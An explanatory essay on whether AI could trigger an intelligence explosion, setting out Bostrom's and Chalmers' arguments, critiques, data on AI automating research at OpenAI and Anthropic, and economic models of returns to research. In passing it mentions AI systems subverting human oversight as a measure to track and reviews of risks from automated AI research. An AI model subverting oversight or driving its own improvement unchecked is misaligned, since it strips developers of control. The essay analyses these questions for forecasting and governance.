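The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the speed of the process explicit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book, sets out Bostrom's equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Some of the effort comes from people and the rest from the system itself, which contributes more as it becomes more intelligent. If R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. If R falls, growth is faster than exponential and can reach infinity in finite time.

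Bostrom's worked model is the one that Thorstad cites, with a first doubling in 7.5 months and infinity at 18. One simple way to get these figures is to let the system do all the work and let R fall by about 42% with each doubling of intelligence. Successive doublings then take 7.5, 4.4, 2.6 and 1.5 months, and so on towards a total of 18. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, this corresponds to an exponent p of about 1.8. Keeping the same first doubling and changing only the behaviour of R produces very different futures:

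| What each doubling of intelligence does to R | Growth | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 42% | Hyperbolic | 17.9 months |
| Leaves it unchanged | Exponential | About 6 years |
| Doubles it | Linear | About 620 years |

The equation gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Benthall also points out that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. Without a separate way to measure R, anyone can explain any pace of progress afterwards by choosing a suitable value. The equation still helps organise the dispute, because it separates how much effort goes into improvement from how much that effort achieves. Thorstad's main objection, that research tends to get harder as it advances, is a claim about R.

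Bostrom also sorted takeoffs, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they last. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, gives three classes:

| Takeoff | Duration |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days |

The classes determine what kinds of response are possible. A legislature might manage to act during a slow takeoff but not during one that lasts a weekend. Thorstad notes that Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely. The worked model is a moderate takeoff. Its curve heads for infinity in a year and a half, which is far slower than the overnight takeover people often imagine. Chalmers allowed decades for each of his later steps, so his argument would still succeed if the takeoff were slow.

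### Is there one quantity called intelligence?

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all wrote as if minds could be ranked from less to more intelligent. There is some support for this in humans, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this pattern by a general factor called *g*, but others regard *g* as a statistical artifact. Chalmers accepted that even if *g* is real, abilities that go together in humans need not go together in machines.

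*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. It argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to people, and that an excellent IQ test score does not guarantee ability elsewhere. This counts against forecasts that infer a general rise in intelligence from a few tests. It also counts against the common sceptical argument that a silly mistake proves a system lacks outstanding general ability.

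The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published article defines them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, on a scale it assumes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any scale people devise will be too human-centred to measure other minds fairly. Chalmers replied that such a scale would at least capture something people care about, so a machine's runaway progress along it would still matter enormously.

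His more substantial answer was to remove intelligence from the argument. In place of one quantity, Chalmers used specific capacities that can be compared between systems, and he needed three assumptions:

- There is a self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability, and more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it.
- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
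- Some capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises whenever G rises far enough.

If people can build a system with 10% more programming ability than their own, then by the first assumption that system can build one with at least 10% more again, and so on, so G passes any level in a finite number of steps. H then passes any level too, because a large enough G produces any given level of H. H can grow more slowly than G. A thousandfold rise in G might bring only a hundredfold rise in H, which would still lead to an explosion but take more generations.

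The restatement largely answers the objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The objection was still partly right, because whether H increases with G is now a separate question for every H. Chalmers thought the link more plausible for science than for happiness, though good designers might become better at creating happy systems without being happy themselves. An explosion confined to programming would transform software but might leave diplomacy or medicine much as they were. Nobody can settle in general how far improving one ability improves others, and Chalmers called this a substantive open question.

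### Brains, bodies and culture

The AI researcher François Chollet, a different kind of critic, doubts that intelligence is something a single system has. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that a brain is specialised for the body and surroundings it evolved with. A human baby's brain in an octopus's body, he wrote, would most likely fail to control it and soon die. In his own summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he added that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence. In his view, most of that intelligence is outside the brain, in tools and institutions, and this larger system has been improving itself for a long time.

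The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published Yudkowsky's essay on the three schools, responded in December 2017 with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. The reply argued that this is a good description of human intelligence from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517.

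These two comparisons support different sides. Humans and chimpanzees have different brains, so the gap between them suggests that brains matter a great deal. People in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the gap between them comes mainly from accumulated knowledge and tools, as Chollet would expect. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes the same distinction, using "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems with technology. A machine could in principle gain from both, since it might have a better brain and also read most of what civilisation has written down.

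Several of Chalmers's commentators similarly objected that machines would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that if these are essential to intelligence, engineers can build them in, with a robot body or a simulated society. His answer supports the possibility of superintelligence, but adding these features may take time. His rough estimate allowed a century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another for the rest of the brain, and a third for bodies and surroundings. An AI system that has to learn from the physical world or from people learns at their pace, which makes a takeoff of days much harder to defend than one of decades.

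Chollet's claim that civilisation already improves itself raises the opposite worry, that an explosion would be nothing new. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point about Chalmers's conclusion, noting that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and that culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that IQ would rise by perhaps 90 points in three hundred years, enough for AI+ but nowhere near the gap between a human and a mouse. By Hanson's account, cultural development took about 100,000 years to produce a gap of that size. Civilisation's self-improvement therefore shows that a feedback loop can run for a very long time without an explosion that people would notice within a lifetime.

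### Are cleverer systems better at designing minds?

Even a system that surpasses people in most respects might be a mediocre designer of its successors. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average person. The difference in their ability was fairly small on any scale that includes mice, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. The example suggests that small differences in ability can have large effects, but it is a single case chosen for its success, and Turing worked in a scientific community that had supplied much of the mathematics and engineering.

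Chalmers's reply to commentators includes a parody that a teacher put to him at a talk in Berkeley. It defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers thought the weak point was the proportionality thesis, since a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. AI design differs in one important way, because engineers can enlarge a machine while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. Still, the parody shows that an argument of Good's form needs separate evidence in each field that better practitioners produce better successors.

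Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tried to calculate how much a cleverer researcher gains (*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, 2026). He treats intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test, given the same knowledge and computing budget. In his model, a researcher with skill β picks a productive hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r are productive, so each test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r. If r is 10%, a researcher with β = 1 always succeeds and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, which makes the first about five times as fast. This advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it never exceeds tenfold, the ratio between the two values of β. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher with β = 0.9 finished between 1.8 and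 8.9 times as fast as one with β = 0.1.

The limit follows from how the model defines intelligence. Skill cannot go above 1, and a cleverer researcher cannot think of kinds of hypotheses that others would miss or learn more from the same test. The result is therefore most convincing for research in which the options are known and testing uses most of the resources. It applies less to fields in which progress depends on new ideas, and AI research includes work of both kinds.

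Benthall reached the stronger conclusion that an explosion driven by a system rewriting its own code is very unlikely. His argument concerns prediction, which he considers part of improving intelligence in any domain. A system that predicts by weighing evidence can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or gather better data. Its calculations can at most become perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions before it sees evidence, and better data has to come from outside. The argument shows that such a system would eventually need more hardware or data, but not that this limit is near human ability. The machines Good and Bostrom describe can also acquire more of both.

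Good's definition requires superiority in every intellectual activity, which is much more than the argument needs. Chalmers noted that the recursion could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, provided it could improve itself or design better successors, though he was not sure that such systems exist. The relevant ability is AI research, and four premises about it and its effects remain to be tested.

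| Premise | Place in the argument | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can take over AI research | Starts the loop | Some essential part of the work still needs people |
| Returns to research hold up | The proportionality thesis, or Bostrom's R | Research gets harder faster than the researchers improve |
| Physical inputs keep pace | Excluded as a resource defeater by Chalmers | Chips, electricity or experiments set a minimum time for each loop |
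| Gains spread to the economy | Turns better machines into a changed human world | Slow sectors hold back the rest |

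## Can AI take over AI research?

The intelligence-explosion argument starts from AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. By late 2026, AI systems did a good deal of that work, mostly under human direction. The work that people still do matters more than its share suggests, because it limits how fast the research as a whole can go.

Suppose a research project takes 100 working days, with 90 spent writing code, running experiments and reporting on them, and 10 spent choosing what to try and judging the results. If AI does the 90 days' work instantly and people still need their 10, the laboratory finishes ten projects in the time it used to spend on one. Further improvement in the AI's share of the work cannot raise the speed-up above tenfold.

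If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/s).

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is eight times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.8× |
| 80% | 5× | 3.3× |
| 90% | 10× | 4.7× |
| 99% | 100× | 7.5× |
| 100% | No limit | 8× |

If AI did its share of the work instantly, raising the automated share of research from 90% to 99% would make research ten times faster, the same gain as automating the first 90%. This assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of human judgement. Researchers might need less if experiments became cheap enough to test twenty ideas without first picking the best one. They might need more because faster agents produce more work for people to check.

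### What agents do at each step

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

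The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and mixes broad categories with single tasks.

| Work at OpenAI | Tasks agents finished alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
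| Communicating findings | 69% |
| Analysing results | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the rise since March may not come from better models alone.

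People still choose most research questions. Agents rarely did high-level planning at OpenAI between January and August. Its researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian report. Staff who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the key ideas. Some who work on the first stage of training had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another still felt better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

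Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested how well models choose the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a clear gain in judgement, though choosing a step within a project is easier than choosing the project.

AI has gone furthest in writing code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders estimate Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, counting scripts and experiments. The low rates for coding tasks at OpenAI are compatible with this estimate because they measure whether AI finishes a task alone, not how much of the code it writes. If an engineer describes a change, rejects two attempts and accepts the third, AI has written every line but has not finished the task alone.

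Agents are much better at monitoring experiments than at starting them. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI links the record to both its agents and a larger supply of compute, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed. They seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting. Traffic on an internal help channel fell, and one team closed its staffed support sessions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

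Judging results is harder to hand over to AI. TechRadar notes that AI work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and OpenAI's staff still think they are better than AI at judging code, data and scientific writing. Mistakes in judging results are especially harmful because these judgements determine what the laboratory tries next.

Training the next model combines all these steps, and people still run the process. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company's researchers and models were creating the next models together, and that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", according to The Random Archivist's *2027*. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less through fully autonomous work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had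 concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Klainerman doubts that automating the separate tasks of AI research will produce a self-sustaining process, and compares the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can make many of the components, but reactions that work separately may fail when combined, and nobody has yet assembled a cell that keeps itself going. The comparison is a useful warning about agents that perform well on isolated tasks. But a laboratory already has a working research process run by people and can automate it one step at a time, while the chemists start with separate chemicals.

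### Longer tasks and the cost of checking

METR rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, usually at a 50% success rate. It estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks, mostly in software, get longer. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

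These figures are rough. The Opus 4.5 estimate rested on only 14 samples, and METR attributed the estimate's upper limit of more than 20 hours to noise. The horizon is also much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. At 80% success it was 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, each about a tenth of the usual figure.

Reliability matters because research tasks depend on one another. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time gets through ten steps without an error only about 11% of the time. If someone can spot each failure immediately, though, the agent can try again. At a success rate of 46%, it needs 2.2 attempts on average if the attempts are independent, which they often are not, since an agent that misreads a task may misread it again. If checking takes a person as long as doing the work, the same agent saves almost no time.

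### How much faster does the work go?

METR has tried to measure this with controlled trials. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools in that trial are now well out of date.

METR (2026) started a successor in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to save time:

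| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the result unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, so they could not tell how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who preferred to work with AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the result probably understates the gain.

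Even an accurate measure of time would not show how much more useful work people do, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a later survey. For example, a researcher who uses agents to build ten unneeded dashboards works much faster but produces little additional value.

Researchers report much larger gains from AI than the trials suggest. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic staff was that the company's Mythos Preview model multiplied their output by four. By October, staff using its most capable unreleased model put the gain at about twelvefold in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR regards such polls as very weak evidence. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and for the framing and lack of detail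 of its questions. Redwood Research also doubted the fourfold figure, and suggested in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that an outside party should interview staff who understand exactly what the question means.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, the agents raise each person's output by about two-thirds. That is still a guess by the people who use the agents, but it is far below twelvefold.

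The amount of code has risen far more. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the figure still implies a large gain. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that researchers divide their time sensibly, so they would not produce so much more code unless it were worth having. On those assumptions, every model that Kwa (2026) tried gives more than a twofold gain in a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree. Much of the new code may go into products rather than research, and people may write more code because their colleagues count it.

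The feedback loop depends on whether a whole laboratory improves its models faster. METR studied this inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with access to staff, compute data and the scores of unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

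The estimate comes largely from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models climbed this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The ratio falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

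METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. This could still be consistent with what the staff reported, because by the formula above, a laboratory whose researchers work twelve times as fast on half of their tasks speeds up by only about 1.85 times overall.

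Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

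More regular reporting would make such estimates easier to judge. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks may be a poor guide to automation in practice. They propose that companies track other measures, including how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes on capital, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight.

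How researchers spend their time is the most direct evidence on the tenfold limit. If agents are taking over the coding, people should be spending more of their hours on the remaining steps. Spending gives a hint about whether machines are replacing labour. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year.

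Nobody has settled which values of these measures should cause alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic reports several of them but has not set levels at which they would trigger limits on automation. The company has a separate early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed that threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

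### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and others quickly verified it, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

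The result shows how far AI can go when checking is easy and certain. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, so a system can try huge numbers of approaches and lose only computing time on the failures. Mathematicians had to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, but they could know it was true without understanding the 17.4 million lines. The proof also shows that AI is not limited to solving problems that mathematicians have neglected.

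It leaves open whether AI can find questions worth asking, since people had been working on this one for more than a century and a half. A month before the proof, Klainerman pointed out that training needs a score to improve, and asked what score would lead a system to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He also contrasted Niels Henrik Abel with Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree and higher. Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of their solutions, and the theory he built transformed algebra. Abel's theorem would have been a good target for a proof-checker, but no one could have specified Galois's theory in advance.

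A correct new idea may give less accurate predictions than the old one for a long time. Patel's *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, gives the example of Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. His model used perfectly circular orbits and predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older model, which put the earth at the centre. A system that kept only the more accurate theory would have rejected the correct idea that the planets orbit the sun.

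### Patel's changed forecast

AI research contains both kinds of problem, but Dwarkesh Patel, who made these interviews for a podcast, thinks it is mostly the kind that AI is already good at. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

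Patel relies partly on the laboratories' figures, such as Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work as of August, up from under 1% in February. But Patel's main argument compares AI research with mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and they value a proof partly for the ideas it brings, whereas AI laboratories mostly want a method that trains a better model, and they can test one by trying it.

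Patel adds that recent progress in AI has needed little new theory and has relied heavily on patiently recombining known ideas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, but many researchers had already seen the value of its central mechanism. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, without that ability. An Anthropic project in AI safety supports the view that persistence can achieve a lot when there is a score to improve. According to gentic.news, two human researchers closed about 23% of a performance gap in a week, while Claude agents closed 97%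 of it at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison is weaker where tests are slow or do not exist. A small experiment can give a quick result, but a laboratory may have to train a full-sized model to learn whether an idea works at that scale, which takes far more time and compute. Other decisions, such as which abilities to measure and whether a higher score means a better model, have no ready-made test. OpenAI's agents finished only 29% of the tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, and those environments supply many of the scores that AI research depends on.

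In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel conceded to critics that the models' weakness at learning still limits their productivity, and called it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. Patel claims that AI research will be automated sooner than most jobs.

Other well-informed forecasters disagree about how soon that will be. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) records a debate in which Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than even odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put the probability at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Erdil still expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

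## Do improvements outpace the rising difficulty of research?

If AI systems take over all of AI research, each improvement makes them more productive researchers but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates if their productivity grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and slows down if it does not. Economists model this with an equation, and much of the modern dispute over an intelligence explosion is about the ratio of two of its parameters.

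### The idea-production equation

The economist Charles Jones developed the equation to explain how research raises productivity in a whole economy. People who apply it to AI usually let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of compute:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

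The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many workers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work and some discoveries have to wait for others.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves each time efficiency quadruples.

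Once AI does the research, L depends on A, and the equation simplifies in four steps:

1. A fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers as software becomes more efficient. If it runs C researchers when A is 1, then L = CA.
2. Putting this into the equation gives dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β).
3. Collecting the powers of A gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).
4. This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β.

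Growth is faster than exponential when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β. Economists express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research. Advocates call the result a software intelligence explosion because the derivation assumes that chips don't improve.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this factor is 0.933, so the doublings get quicker. With the values swapped, it is 1.07, and they get slower. Times in the table are in units of the first doubling.

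| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.933 times as long as the last | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | As long as the last | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.07 times as long as the last | 13.9 | 27.9 |

In the top row, all the doublings together take less than 15 times as long as the first, however many there are, which makes the growth singular. In the bottom row, growth never stops but keeps slowing.

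If the first doubling takes a month, efficiency is a thousand times higher after seven and a half months in the top row and after fourteen in the bottom one. Being on the slower side of the threshold therefore delays that gain by about half a year. The two cases diverge sharply only later, and people who had already seen a thousandfold gain in a little over a year might not care much which case they were in.

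The value of r also does not determine how quickly progress accelerates. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is again 1.2, but the doubling times shrink faster, and the whole series takes only about nine times as long as the first doubling.

### Estimates from past research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the question with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up whenever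 each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

The equation also applies to human researchers, so r can be estimated before research is automated. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the rising number of researchers must exactly offset the rising difficulty. This means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months while effort doubles every twelve, r is about 1.3.

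Efficiency is the easier half to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). An informal analysis estimated that the price of using a model of a given standard had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper chips and thinner profit margins contributed to the drop. Eth and Davidson settled on an estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months.

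Effort is harder. Epoch's estimate for image recognition counted the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, and treated their number as the amount of research. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch's central estimates of r for this and four other kinds of software:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a class of logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
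| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within limits | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

The estimate of r for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile), so r could be below 1 even in the best-studied case. Eth and Davidson think the other four fields are weaker evidence about leading AI systems. From all the evidence, they estimate that r for AI software is roughly 1 to 4.

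Eth and Davidson then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the human researchers behind these figures had more compute every year and a software intelligence explosion would not. Each increase in compute let past researchers find easy improvements that worked only at the new scale. On a fixed stock of chips, those improvements would run out. Eth and Davidson expect other factors to partly offset this, since more efficient software lets each experiment use less compute, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They conclude that an explosion on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely" and that nobody can be confident either way.

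The equation also ignores the time needed to train each new generation of models. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, might let them train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it, provided runs could keep getting shorter, which Eth and Davidson regard as an open question.

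They expect automation to start with a jump. The chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a good human researcher, software might start doubling every month or two. But an early system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

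After such a start, the gains could be large even if progress then slowed. With a first doubling in one month and r at 0.7, the next four doublings would take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve roughly thirtyfold in under a year and then slow down markedly. With r at 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures leave out the duplication of effort that λ represents, which would make the doubling times in the second series shrink more slowly.

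*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), turns the argument into a simulation. The simulation keeps compute fixed, and its results depend mainly on three quantities: the jump in research speed when automated researchers arrive, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Even a high r produces little progress if software is only a few doublings from those limits.

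*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* does not add an independent measurement of r. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it and the other study from Forethought, a research organisation, both draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so agreement between the two studies is weak evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that half the inputs to one of the main estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that a formal model would make guesses look like evidence. The criticism of the inputs is fair, but the model is still useful for working out which guesses matter most.

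### How solid are the estimates?

Two researchers who worked with these data at Epoch AI find them less convincing. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made their own estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values were all above 1, with language models the highest, but the estimates were so uncertain that the true values could fall on either side of that threshold.

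Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding which research to count. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which pass information around a network's layers and owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that work, but counting all vision papers as well includes a great deal of research that has nothing to do with language.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, r comes out just under 1. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where researchers and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting those researchers and that compute would lower the measured growth of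 research effort and raise r.

The weight on compute weakens the case for an explosion more than any of the counting problems do. Compute seems to account for about two-thirds of laboratories' spending. If it has the same share in a standard economic formula for research effort, doubling the number of researchers alone raises effort by only 26% (a factor of the cube root of two). In a software intelligence explosion only the number of researchers grows, so the effective value of r would be a third of the measured one. An r of 1.4 would become 0.47, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates would fall below 1. Software alone would then need a measured r above 3 to cause an explosion.

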